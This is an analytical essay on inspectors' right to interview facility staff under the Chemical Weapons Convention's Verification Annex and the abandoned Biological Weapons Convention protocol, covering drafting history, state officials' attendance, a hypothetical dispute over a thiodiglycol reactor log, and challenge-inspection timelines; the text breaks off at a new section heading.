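# Inspectors' right to interview people under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft Biological Weapons Convention protocol

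## Inspections, interviews and the two weapons treaties

On-site inspection is a way of checking that a state complies with an arms control treaty. International inspectors visit its factories, laboratories or military depots. Each member state declares what it holds and where, and the inspectors usually start by comparing this declaration with what they find. Guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department, which implements the chemical weapons treaty in the United Kingdom, describes this as checking a state's declarations "first hand".

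The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in 1993, lets inspectors interview staff at a site, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001 that would have provided for inspectors and set rules for their interviews, then abandoned it.

### What an interview adds

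An inspection under the CWC follows a fixed order. The inspecting organisation notifies the state, the team arrives at an agreed point of entry, and the state helps it to reach the site within twelve hours. Facility staff then brief the inspectors for up to three hours on what the plant does and how to move around it safely. At American plants, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the compilation of US federal rules, the team then inspects storage areas, reaction vessels, laboratories and waste handling, and may take photographs, examine records and formally interview staff. The treaty also allows samples, which state or plant staff normally take while the inspectors watch.

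Each method has limits. A sample shows that a substance is present but not why anyone made it. The fullest comparison of the other methods comes from VEREX, a group of government experts that BWC members set up in 1991 to study how they might verify their treaty. Its final report (VEREX, 1993) assessed 21 possible measures, including interviewing. The experts found that visual inspection can reveal equipment unrelated to a site's declared work. But most biological equipment has both peaceful and hostile uses, and inspectors are unlikely to learn anything about a machine that someone has already removed. Records can link people, activities and buildings, but a violator could keep two complete sets, one of them false. VEREX raised this risk about off-site audits.

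Interviews fill some of these gaps. VEREX listed what inspectors might hope to learn from staff: what the facility is for, whether soldiers or civilians run it, who pays for it, which rooms are off limits, whether its scientists may publish their findings, and whether it stores more raw material than its declared work needs. Swabbing a fermenter would not answer these questions. Purpose also matters in law, because the CWC (consolidated text, OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*) counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspectors can weigh the amounts, but they have to infer intention from documents, the layout of the site, or what people tell them.

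VEREX judged that interviews could produce a considerable amount of information, but it rated their ability to resolve doubts about compliance "low" and concluded that they would be useful only in combination with other measures. Staff might refuse to cooperate, use training in how to evade questions, or lie. These judgments rest on discussion among experts, not on measurement, and the group's examination of interviewing lists only one background document, a Dutch paper on telling permitted from prohibited microbiology. Experience with nuclear inspections suggests that interviews are more valuable than VEREX judged. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, one participant names access to individuals as a primary lesson of Iraq in the 1990s.

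### Why states limit it

Governments most often cite commercial secrecy as the reason. A question about one chemical can lead an engineer to explain a whole process, which a competitor would pay to learn. VEREX listed the leaking of proprietary information as a drawback of interviews, and a paper from the 1994 BWC Special Conference, where member states took up the VEREX findings, noted that any measure should protect such information. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that leads on inspections of most private plants, advises firms to identify confidential business information and anything touching national security before the team arrives. In Singapore, government officers act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the plant's representatives, partly to keep the facility's information confidential, according to Singapore Customs' *OPCW Inspection Process*.

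The size of the risk to commercial secrets remains unclear. VEREX heard about two practice inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The governments reported that access had not compromised commercial secrets in either case. But two exercises with willing hosts are weak evidence, and VEREX said that consensus on protecting such information would need further work.

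States also dislike having foreign officials question their citizens. The CWC requires inspectors to respect local law, disturb the facility as little as possible and, as far as their mandate permits, stay out of the state's internal affairs.

Another motive, which no government admits to, is that a state that is cheating wants its own people in the room to hear the questions and watch the person answering. This is difficult for treaty drafters because the same rule allowing officials to attend serves both an honest state with a trade secret and a dishonest state with a weapons programme, and an inspector facing a silent official cannot easily tell which kind of state the official represents.

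The balance can be quite different when the Security Council imposes inspections on a state. It did so in Iraq after the 1991 war, and its inspectors had the authority to go anywhere and inspect anything they thought relevant. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN commissions that did this work, calls those powers "unlikely to be a blue print" for later inspections. States that voluntarily join a treaty write the rules for their own inspection, knowing that they may one day be inspected under them.

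### The two treaties

The CWC forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and it requires them to destroy any weapons and weapons factories they have. Each member must file declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty. Its staff body, the Technical Secretariat, employs the inspectors, and its Director-General issues written instructions, called the inspection mandate, for each inspection. The OPCW's *Inspectorate Division* page lists several types of mission, including planned verification, challenge inspections (short-notice inspections that one state requests because it suspects another) and investigations of alleged use.

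The BWC forbids weapons made from microbes and toxins but deliberately leaves each member to police itself. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), a briefing by the head of the treaty's small UN support unit, quotes a British speech of July 1969 arguing that verification in the usual sense was not possible for biological weapons. The speaker said that the agents were generally the same ones that medicine needs, and that a building no bigger than a small house or a large garage could produce a militarily significant quantity. Some states refused to join at first because they thought the treaty too weak.

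Pressure for something stronger led to VEREX, then to a special conference in 1994, and then to the Ad Hoc Group, the body of BWC member states that negotiated the protocol. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired VEREX and later the Ad Hoc Group. The chemical and biological efforts overlapped in time, but the protocol's drafters already had the finished CWC in front of them, which explains a good deal about the protocol.

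| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1972 | States sign the BWC in London, Moscow and Washington |
| March 1975 | The BWC enters into force |
| March 1992 to September 1993 | VEREX meets four times and assesses 21 measures |
| January 1993 | States begin signing the CWC |
| 1994 | A special conference of BWC members creates the Ad Hoc Group |
| 1995 to 1997 | The Ad Hoc Group holds preliminary and conceptual discussions |
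| April 1997 | The CWC enters into force and the OPCW begins work |
| 1997 to 2001 | The Ad Hoc Group negotiates a draft protocol line by line |
| 30 March 2001 | Tóth issues a complete compromise draft, the composite text |
| Later in 2001 | The United States declines to support the draft and the talks collapse |

Feakes notes that the composite text resembled the CWC in structure. It had declarations, visits to check them, and investigations where one state suspected another, and it would have created an organisation for biological weapons modelled on the OPCW. The text never became law, but the agenda of the BWC members' current working group explicitly includes verification for the first time in 20 years, according to UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute.

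### How to read an annex and a bracketed draft

The articles of the CWC contain the main promises, and its annexes contain most of the detail. Article IV, for instance, makes every place where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons subject to on-site inspection "in accordance with" the relevant part of the Verification Annex, so a state that accepts the article also accepts the annex's procedure. Inspectors' powers, including the power to interview, therefore depend on the wording of the annex, where small differences matter a great deal. "Inspectors shall have the right to" gives inspectors an entitlement and obliges the state to let them use it. "Shall" on its own imposes a duty, "may" leaves a choice, and phrases such as "to the extent possible" weaken a duty without removing it.

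Part II of the annex holds general rules for all inspections, while Parts III to XI hold rules for particular kinds, which take precedence where the two differ. Part X therefore applies first to interviews in a challenge inspection, and Part II covers whatever Part X leaves out. The Technical Secretariat's inspection manual ranks next after the annex, followed by agreements about individual facilities and finally the mandate for the specific inspection.

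These rules bind states, and they apply to individual chemists only through national law, such as the British Chemical Weapons Act of 1996.

For most of the negotiation, the draft BWC protocol was a rolling text, a working draft that the Ad Hoc Group kept revising, with square brackets around any words that delegations had not agreed. In the invented line "The team [shall][may] interview staff [who consent]", one side wants a duty, another wants a choice, and at least one delegation wants a consent rule that another rejects. The brackets do not show who wanted what, or how strongly, so the reader can safely conclude only that staff interviews were under discussion. Brackets around a whole paragraph mean that delegations disagreed about whether to have the rule at all.

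Feakes counted 23 articles, six annexes, eight appendices and 1,100 pairs of brackets in the last rolling text. The composite text has far cleaner wording, but this does not mean that states had agreed on it. Tóth, the chairman, wrote it as his best guess at a compromise. Some states accepted it as a basis for further talks, others opposed it, and many asked for changes. Unbracketed words in the rolling text had at least survived the objections of the delegations in the room, whereas those in the composite text may have had no backing beyond Tóth's judgement of what might pass.

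### Eight questions for every interview clause

Any rule on interviews, whether in force or only drafted, has to settle the questions below or leave inspectors and officials to argue over them on the spot. Negotiators of an agreement restricting AI development would face the same questions, because a developer's staff may know about training runs and research methods that inspectors could never discover by counting computer chips. States would have familiar reasons to restrict the questioning, since those staff also know trade secrets and their governments may see the work as a matter of national security.

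1. Who may be interviewed? A clause can cover the staff on site that day, or it can reach former employees, officials, doctors and patients. VEREX noted that ordinary personnel usually know nothing of prohibited work, because those in charge keep it from them, and that interviewing managers as well would give more precise answers.

2. Who else attends? The attendance rule may require a representative of the inspected state to be there, may merely permit it, or may let the interviewee decide. This is the point on which the chemical treaty and the Iraq mandates differ most sharply.

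3. Must the interviewee consent? VEREX took the view that nobody may force staff into a trial-like interview. Consent protects the individual, but a government can lean on an employee to withhold it and then present the refusal as a personal decision.

4. What may the inspectors ask about? In the CWC the inspection mandate sets the outer limit, and the team must not go beyond it.

5. Who may object to a question, and on what ground? Under the CWC the inspected state can make a relevance objection, that is, it can claim that a question has nothing to do with the inspection. Other possible grounds include confidentiality and national law. It also matters whether an objection ends the matter or only delays the answer.

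6. What follows a refusal? Inspectors cannot make anyone speak. The general remedy in the CWC is diplomatic: if a state's cooperation falls short, the Director-General asks it for clarification, and if the uncertainty persists he informs the Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that supervises the OPCW's work.

7. Who interprets, and who keeps the record? An interpreter employed by the inspected state hears everything and can soften an answer in passing. Recordings give inspectors something to check later, although VEREX warned that a recording device may make people less willing to talk.

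8. What protects the interviewee afterwards? VEREX counted the possible punishment of interviewees among the limits of the method. Part II of the CWC's annex gives inspectors the personal inviolability of diplomats, and contains no provision at all for the safety of the people they question.

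## The Chemical Weapons Convention's general interview clause

The CWC's general rule on interviews is paragraph 46 of Part II of the Verification Annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government reprint of the treaty text. The first of its five sentences gives inspectors a right to interview staff. The other four cover what inspectors may ask and what happens when the inspected state does not want a question answered. Other paragraphs of Part II, on interpreters, escorts, records and reports, affect how useful the right is in practice.

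### The right to interview

Inspectors "shall have the right to interview any facility personnel". A state accepts that right when it joins the treaty, but employees have not agreed to it themselves, and paragraph 46 does not oblige them to speak. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, written by American officials before the treaty took effect, describes this as a "limited right" and says that staff are "not absolutely required to answer questions". The officials had in mind the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which lets people refuse to incriminate themselves.

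The word "any" leaves the choice of interviewee with the inspectors, who can ask for the night-shift operator even if the company offers the plant manager. But "facility personnel" is a fairly narrow group. It plainly covers the people who work at the site, from the director to the maintenance crew. It is hard to stretch it to a chemist who retired last year or a ministry official who supervises the plant from the capital. A state that wanted to keep a knowledgeable scientist away from inspectors could transfer her before they arrived, and paragraph 46 would give them no right to follow her. (Victims and witnesses of an alleged attack come under separate rules.)

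The same sentence requires interviews to take place "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party", so inspectors have a right to interview people only when those representatives are present.

It is less clear whether the officials must attend or merely may. Under paragraph 41, representatives accompany the team if the state requests it, and under paragraph 49 they have the right to observe everything the team does to verify compliance. Since these paragraphs already let a state sit in on interviews, the extra words in paragraph 46 suggest that the drafters meant attendance to be a condition. But the rule exists for the state's benefit, and a state can normally waive a benefit. American officials expected some routine inspections of chemical companies to have no government escort. If attendance were a strict condition, inspectors could interview nobody at those plants,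 and any state could prevent interviews by staying away. Paragraph 41 also forbids escorts to delay or hinder the team. The better reading is probably that the state may waive attendance but the inspectors may not require it to.

The representatives must be the state's. Part II lets representatives of either the state or the facility take photographs and samples, but paragraph 46 mentions only the state. A company therefore has no right of its own to have a lawyer or manager in the room, though the state can presumably bring one. Part II does not limit how many officials may attend, or specify whether they may speak during the interview or confer with the employee before she answers.

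The rules for particular kinds of inspection can displace these general rules under paragraph 66. American officials stressed that the specific rules need only differ from the general ones, even if the two don't conflict outright. They thought this mattered most in challenge inspections, where a state can use managed access to negotiate limits on interviews.

### What inspectors may ask, and who owes the answer

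Inspectors may request only information that is "necessary for the conduct of the inspection", which ties their questions to the inspection mandate (paragraph 39). If the mandate is to check how much of one chemical a plant made, the price a customer paid for it is hard to call necessary.

The necessity test for inspectors' requests is stricter than the relevance test for the state's objections. If shipping records already show how much of the chemical left the plant, for example, the customer's name may still be relevant but is no longer obviously necessary. An inspector should then not ask for it, but the state could not properly object on grounds of relevance if the inspector did. Few people at a plant would draw this distinction during an interview, but either side could use it in a later dispute.

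The same sentence obliges the inspected state to supply the necessary information on request, which may be more useful to inspectors than the right to interview. If an operator stays silent, the state must still provide the information from another source, such as a manager, a log or its own files. American officials read the paragraph this way, with individuals free to keep quiet but the state required to provide what the inspection needs. The inspectors then lose the operator's own account and get the information second-hand, from the party they are inspecting.

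Inspectors have more freedom with documents than with interviews. Paragraph 47 lets them inspect the records "they deem relevant", so they judge relevance themselves. Paragraph 46 lets the state object to questions that "are deemed not relevant" but does not specify who judges relevance. Presumably the state does, since it holds the right to object. If the state objects to a question, inspectors can therefore often ask for the document that would contain the answer.

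### Objections and refusals

Under paragraph 46, the only ground for objecting to a question is that it is irrelevant. The paragraph does not mention trade secrets. A state can protect those under a separate annex on confidential information, which includes measures to prevent disclosure during inspections. In principle, then, a relevant question about a secret process needs some kind of answer, but an official guarding a secret unrelated to weapons will probably judge the question irrelevant, and nobody at the site has the authority to overrule him.

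After an objection to a question, the head of the inspection team can object in turn and explain why the question is relevant. The team then gives the question in writing to the inspected state, which replies instead of the operator. Paragraph 46 sets no deadline for the reply and does not require anyone to consult the person who was asked.

A written answer has some advantages for the inspectors. It commits the government, and they can compare it with records later, whereas an operator can take back something he said in a noisy control room. But they can't ask the operator a follow-up question or notice him hesitate. Even a weak objection therefore helps a state that wants to hide something, because it moves the question from a person who may know the answer to an office that has time to prepare one. The only drawback for the state is what the team writes in its report.

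Under the clause's fifth sentence, the team "may note any refusal to permit interviews or to allow questions to be answered", along with any explanation given. The note is optional, but paragraph 62 requires the final report to describe how the state cooperated. A team that left out a serious refusal could hardly meet that requirement. American officials expected that if a state did not require or allow staff to answer, the team would "almost certainly" record it, whatever the reason.

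Read literally, the sentence covers refusals by the state, since only the state can "permit" or "allow". It does not mention operators who decline, or appear to decline, by their own choice. Inspectors can still describe such refusals when they report on the state's cooperation.

### Interpreters, notes and copies

Deleting the words about attendance from paragraph 46 would not make interviews private, because state representatives could still observe them under paragraph 49. The state also supplies the interpreter, since paragraph 26 requires it to provide or arrange interpretation "to the extent necessary for the performance of interviewing and other tasks", along with services such as transport, lodging and meals. The OPCW repays the cost.

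The OPCW can avoid depending on that interpreter by sending someone who speaks the language, but the state has some control over that choice too. Only inspectors and assistants on an approved list may carry out verification, and a state can reject anyone proposed for the list without giving a reason. It can also object later to someone it has accepted, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. A government that found an inspector too skilful at questioning could therefore keep her away from future inspections. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, though, the state may not try to remove a member of that team. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the problem to the Executive Council.

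The inspection team's papers have the same protection as a diplomat's, so local police may not seize them. Under paragraph 50, however, the state receives copies, on request, of the information and data that the OPCW has gathered about its facility. At the end of the inspection, the team must also give the state its preliminary findings and copies of any written information it plans to take away. These rules seem to cover interview notes, so even if an employee managed to speak to inspectors alone, the government could have the notes the next day.

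### Consent, privacy and reprisal

Nothing in Part II requires inspectors to obtain the interviewee's consent. This may make little difference during questioning if the employee can keep silent. It matters more beforehand, because the inspectors request the interview, the state permits or refuses it, and the employee has no formal part in the decision. She also has no right to have a lawyer, obtain a copy of the notes or correct them, although the state can obtain a copy and comment on the final report. National law may fill some of these gaps, as the Fifth Amendment does in the United States.

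The interviews are not private, for the reasons already given. Part II does nothing to protect interviewees, so it has no arrangement for finding out whether anyone punished an employee for what she told the inspectors. The team must leave the country as soon as possible after the closing formalities, while the employee stays behind with the people who heard her answers. If the team later learned that the company had dismissed her, protesting might conflict with the inspectors' duty to stay out of the state's internal affairs, since their mandate would rarely cover the dismissal.

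In the OPCW's table of contents for the Convention, Part II has a section on the rights of the inspection team and the inspected state but none on the rights of the people inspectors question. None of the treaty's 24 articles has a heading on protecting those people either.

### The drafts of 1989 to 1992

Governments negotiated the CWC in an Ad Hoc Committee of the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body for arms control talks in Geneva. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) describes two working groups whose subjects bear on interviews. One, under Andrej Cima of Czechoslovakia, dealt with confidentiality when inspectors check that civilian chemical plants are not making weapons. The other, under Sadaaki Numata of Japan, worked on guidelines for inspectors in challenge inspections. Much of the draft convention was still in dispute.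 For example, delegations had bracketed part of the basic promise to destroy chemical weapons because they disagreed about whether it should cover weapons under a state's "jurisdiction" or only those under its control.

According to records that the Conference on Disarmament published in 1992, the committee's chairman was still holding consultations on challenge inspections and on the related part of a Protocol on Inspection Procedures. On 12 March that year Australia submitted a complete draft convention, which the Conference on Disarmament (1992) reprinted. Its interview clause is almost word for word the one now in force. It refers to the "inspection team chief" where the treaty has the head of the inspection team, and to information necessary "to" the conduct of the inspection where the treaty has "for". It contains the same attendance rule, relevance objection, written question and optional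 note of a refusal.

The committee's chairman issued his own text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), on 22 June. Its paragraph 46 already has the final wording, which the Conference's next revision, dated 10 August, keeps. The March and June drafts agree so closely that they probably had a common source in the committee's earlier work. If so, the substance of the clause was settled before March 1992, and the last months of negotiation added only small corrections of style.

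The rules surrounding the interview clause changed a little more. The Australian draft gave the inspected state the right to accompany the team "at all times" while it was in the country. The chairman's text omits this wording but keeps the right to observe verification and the separate rule on escorts at the state's request. The chairman also allowed facility representatives, as well as state representatives, to take photographs for the inspectors, but he made no such change to the interview clause.

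These 1992 texts contain rules without explanations, and paragraph 46 has no brackets in any of them, so they do not show which governments pressed for the attendance rule or whether anyone opposed it.

### The case for having officials present

The fullest official reasoning is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis, though most of it concerns matters related to interviews rather than interviews themselves. American officials wrote that an inspected state has to balance requests for access against the need to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. Local staff take the photographs, and normally the samples, at the inspectors' request. According to the analysis, this is meant to reduce opportunities to collect things unrelated to the inspection.

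The same argument applies to interviews, perhaps more strongly, because an answer can go further beyond the declared chemical than a photograph can, and an official in the room can stop the person answering.

Other reasons follow from the clause itself. A state cannot object to a question it has not heard. It must also supply necessary information when an employee does not, so its officials need to know what the inspectors asked for. Accuracy is another reason. A misunderstood answer could end up in a report to the Director-General, and someone who knows the plant might correct it on the spot. This reason is the weakest, because paragraph 60 already requires a meeting at the end of the inspection to clear up ambiguities.

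Officials can also attend interviews as part of ordinary hospitality. NACWC, the Indian body that implements the treaty, expects escort officers at industrial inspections to ensure their "smooth and satisfactory conduct" and to handle reception, customs clearance and transport. An official who has spent two days looking after the inspectors will seem to belong at an interview, regardless of how the employee feels about him.

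These arguments justify letting the state know what the inspectors ask, but they do less to justify having its officials present while the employee answers. A company's own technical manager would usually be better than a civil servant at recognising a trade secret, yet paragraph 46 provides for the civil servant's presence instead. If the concern is relevance, officials could check the questions beforehand and then leave. However, questions prepared in advance are easier to evade, and states would have to trust inspectors to keep to the list. The negotiators of the BWC protocol tried different wording.

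### A disputed question to a plant operator

A hypothetical case shows how the paragraphs work together. A company declares that it makes thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks and a raw material for mustard gas. Inspectors arrive on 1 June with a mandate to check the declared quantity. One reactor's log shows that it ran on eleven nights in March, but the production sheets account for only eight. An inspector asks the night-shift operator, through a state interpreter and with an official from the national authority present, what was in the reactor on the other three nights.

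The official objects that the plant made a different product for another customer on those nights, and that the inspection is about thiodiglycol. The head of the team replies that a reactor capable of making the declared chemical ran on nights the declaration does not cover, so the answer bears directly on the quantity. She writes the question down and gives it to the official, and the operator goes back to work without answering.

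The team does not have to wait for the reply. It can ask for the batch sheets, the shift logs and records of the March raw material deliveries, because the inspectors decide which records are relevant. It can ask headquarters in The Hague for advice. Under paragraph 51, it can also ask the state's representative to clear up an ambiguity. This route is firmer than the written question because the representative must provide the clarification during the inspection, and if the ambiguity remains, the inspectors must notify the Technical Secretariat immediately and include it in their report. A prudent team leader would put her question in both forms. She cannot stay longer without the agreement of the state's representative.

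According to a written reply that arrives on 3 June, the last day, workers were cleaning the reactor on the three nights and it held no product. This contradicts what the official said two days earlier. The reply may be true and the official may have been mistaken, but the team now has two explanations, neither from the operator who was there, and can put both in its report.

The rest of the process runs on fixed dates.

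| Latest date | What must happen | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | The team meets the state's representatives and plant managers and gives them its written preliminary findings. The representative countersigns to show that he has taken notice of them. | 60 |
| 13 June | The inspectors finish a confidential final report, limited to facts relevant to compliance, which also covers the state's cooperation. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. | 62 |
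| Immediately afterwards | The state receives the report and may add written comments. | 63 |
| 3 July | The report and the comments go to the Director-General. | 63 |
| No date set | If uncertainties remain or cooperation was poor, the Director-General asks the state for clarification. | 64 |
| Without delay, if that fails | The Director-General informs the Executive Council. | 65 |

The case might end at the second-to-last step. If the state produces cleaning records and a delivery log with no unexplained raw materials, the missing nights no longer matter much. If it produces nothing, the Director-General has to inform the Council because the uncertainty is unresolved, even though nobody has found any prohibited chemical.

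If the official had not objected and the operator had instead shaken his head and said nothing, the procedure for written questions would not apply, because it begins with an objection by the state. The team would have to rely on the state's general duty to supply necessary information, or on paragraph 51. It would also have to decide how to describe the operator's silence without being able to ask him privately whether the choice was his own.

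Few people would read that description. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis, the OPCW must send reports of challenge inspections to all member states but need not do so for routine ones. Unless the matter reached the Executive Council, other governments might never learn that an official had stopped the operator from answering.

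## Interviews at declared chemical plants and in challenge inspections

The OPCW keeps its reports on routine inspections confidential, so outsiders cannot read what inspectors asked a plant's staff or count how often an official stopped an answer. Public documents include the advice governments give to companies, a draft agreement that the United States wrote for its own plants, and the blank form on which inspectors write up their findings. These make it fairly clear how governments expect an interview to go, but outsiders must largely infer what happens in practice.

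### Routine inspections and how often they happen

The treaty groups the chemicals it monitors into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, Schedule 2 those with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in large quantities. Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, because many of these plants could switch to toxic products.

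| Site | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | No limit | Required |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Usual |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Other chemical production | 120 hours | 24 hours | None |

(A facility agreement is a contract between the OPCW and the inspected state that fixes the procedures at one site.)

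The United Kingdom receives about ten inspections a year, according to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for industry, since updated. Operators of its Schedule 2 sites can expect an inspection every three or four years. For Schedule 3 and other chemical plants combined, the treaty limits each country to three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a ceiling of 20, which a country reaches at 340 such sites. The United States applies the figure of 20 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility agreements* (2024).

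Years can pass between visits, so an employee who has to answer an inspector's questions has probably never done so before. Two to four inspectors normally have a single day at a Schedule 3 plant, and they spend part of it touring the plant and reviewing the company's records, which leaves little time for a long formal interview.

### Who answers the questions

An OPCW fact sheet in *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the training manual for escort officers from India's National Authority (NACWC), describes routine inspections as cooperative events in which inspectors do not act as investigators. In keeping with this, the UK National Authority asks companies to have people on hand who can explain each process, ideally plant and laboratory managers, and inspectors question them during the site tour. Companies also supply organisation charts showing whom the team is likely to meet.

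Paragraph 46 lets inspectors choose whom to interview, and the British guide tells companies to give inspectors access to staff working in the areas they visit. But a team with one day at a site will probably speak mostly to the people the company puts forward. VEREX expected managers to give more precise answers, so the inspectors may lose little by this if the company is honest.

Inspectors base their questions on the inspection mandate, which usually requires them to check the declared figures and confirm that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals or diverting scheduled chemicals to weapons. At plants handling scheduled chemicals, they work out a mass balance by adding up everything the plant bought, made, used, sold and lost over one or more years and checking whether the totals agree. Staff have to explain how they arrived at the declared numbers.

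Inspectors may also ask about a site's equipment and supplies. The UK National Authority tells companies to expect interest in corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing and the medicines that first-aiders keep. It gives no reason, but a plant handling nerve agents would need most of these things. Inspectors may therefore learn as much from a first-aider who can explain an unusual medicine as from the plant manager.

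Government officials stay close to the inspectors throughout an inspection. The British escort team usually consists of two civil servants and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, and it asks for a room near the inspectors to deal with their questions. Indian law requires an officer to accompany the inspectors, observe everything they do and supply clarifications himself. If something is ambiguous, the escorts consult the plant's staff before answering.

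This probably settles most misunderstandings quickly, since the escorts know what the treaty requires and the staff often don't. It also means a question about an odd log entry may never reach the operator who wrote it.

### The American draft agreement

The most detailed public rules for interviews are in two American model facility agreements, one for Schedule 1 sites and one for Schedule 2 sites, which have the same interview section. These drafts show what American officials wanted, and the OPCW may not have accepted all of it. The Department of Commerce once included them as supplements to its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. The current contents list of *15 CFR Part 716* marks both supplements as reserved, so they are no longer part of the regulations, but the US government's treaty website still carries them under the title *Facility Agreements*. According to BIS rules, American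 officials and the inspectors draft the actual agreement for a Schedule 1 site together during the first inspection.

Under the drafts, inspectors would give the state the names or positions of the people they want to interview. The state would produce them within 24 hours, and could ask for the questions in writing first or recommend a panel interview instead of individual ones. A government representative and someone from the plant would sit in, and the state could insist on a lawyer. The employee, the officials, the plant's representative and the lawyer could interrupt the interview to confer. The state could restrict the content to information "directly related to the mandate or purpose of the inspection".

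Nearly every step in the draft adds something to paragraph 46. The treaty lets an official object only to a particular question, but the draft gives the state a general right to limit the subject. The 24-hour allowance could use up a quarter of a 96-hour inspection. Interviews can give inspectors unprepared replies, which documents cannot, but advance questions and breaks to confer remove most of that advantage. Under the draft's terms, the treaty prevails if an agreement conflicts with it, so inspectors could have contested some of these rules.

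The draft is better for the employee in some ways. It makes the inspectors' right subject to American legal protections for individuals, which matter when she is answering questions in front of her own government. It also provides for her company to attend the interview, which paragraph 46 does not. But the lawyer attends at the state's insistence, and nothing in the interview section lets her ask for one of her own.

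The most important rule may be that, outside interviews, inspectors can speak to plant personnel only through the inspected state's representatives. They could not, for example, directly ask an operator about a valve while walking past it.

### Confidential answers and recorded disputes

Governments take some care to protect confidential documents. The American draft sorts documents into those inspectors may take off site, those they may use only on site, and those they may read only under supervision. Restricted papers go back to the state or into a jointly sealed container for the next inspection. In Britain, before the inspection team leaves, officials check that it has erased its hard drives and is taking nothing without the plant's consent. Unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime.

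None of this works well for speech, because an inspector cannot return what she has heard. This is probably why the American draft uses lawyers and limits on content to control answers before they are given.

After the interview, the main protection is the classification of the report. The UK National Authority reprints the OPCW's report template for plants that make unlisted chemicals, which has an annex listing each interview with the interviewee, the interviewers, the time, the type of recording and a confidentiality classification. The OPCW therefore expects interviews even at the lowest-risk sites, and expects to keep some record of them. The government receives a signed copy of the report and passes one to the plant, so the employer has a list of the staff who gave interviews.

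The OPCW grades discrepancies at three levels. Small errors, such as a wrong address or number of plants, are common, and inspectors note them and ask the company to correct its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as an undeclared plant or badly inaccurate production figures, and the British guide describes the worldwide number each year as relatively low. An "uncertainty" is very rare and suggests to other states that the country is not complying.

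The guide lists missing or withheld records and insufficient access to buildings as examples of an uncertainty, but not a refused interview. A refusal might still lead to an uncertainty, but the omission suggests that inspectors worry more about missing records than about refusals. British law has a similar emphasis, allowing prosecution for inadequate records or for denying the team access. An objection to a question would more likely appear among the report's pending issues or in its section on the state's cooperation. The Technical Secretariat would then take it up with the country's national authority, as the Indian manual describes for ambiguities that the team could not resolve on site.

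The guide gives no figure for objections to questions. UNIDIR (2023) found that the OPCW has handled various failures to implement the treaty with steps such as informal clarification and technical assistance. Any disputes over interviews probably end in the same quiet way.

### Challenge inspections and the time before the first question

Challenge inspections can take place at any site, declared or not. No state has yet requested or received one, according to the UK National Authority's updated guide.

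By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but no government had asked for a challenge inspection. Tucker (2002) edited *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed a hypothetical case. He gave several reasons for governments' reluctance to request inspections, including the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request.

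Part X of the Verification Annex sets a strict timetable for challenge inspections. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. Most of the other time limits start when the inspection team lands.

| Hours from arrival | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
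| 0 | The team presents its mandate |
| 12 after | The state begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 after | The team reaches the edge of the site |
| 72 after | Talks on the exact perimeter end |
| 108 after | Inspectors get access inside the perimeter |
| 192 after | The inspection ends, after 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it |

A state that uses all its time can therefore have five days between learning the location and the first staff interview. Five days is enough to clean a reactor and more than enough to agree on a story or send someone on leave. The US Defense Department considered the 108 hours an absolute right, but this is disputed.

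Perimeter controls do little to keep employees on site. Inspectors may check departing lorries and tankers, but not personal cars or people entering the site. During one trial at a commercial plant, the shift changed while the team was monitoring the exits. Dozens of vehicles left, and the inspectors concentrated on large trucks. The exit rules would not have let them stop an employee from driving home.

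The workshop's scenario, which a US Defense Department official wrote, included a simple way for a state to use this gap. The team enters the site on a Sunday morning and discovers on Monday that the authorities have told every worker to stay at home, leaving only the manager there. Officials explain that the empty site gives inspectors better access. The state has not refused an interview, so the rule on noting refusals does not clearly apply, yet the team has the right to interview "any facility personnel" and only one person to interview. The team could ask for named workers to return but could not compel anyone to come. It could also describe the episode when it reported on access.

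### The observer and managed access

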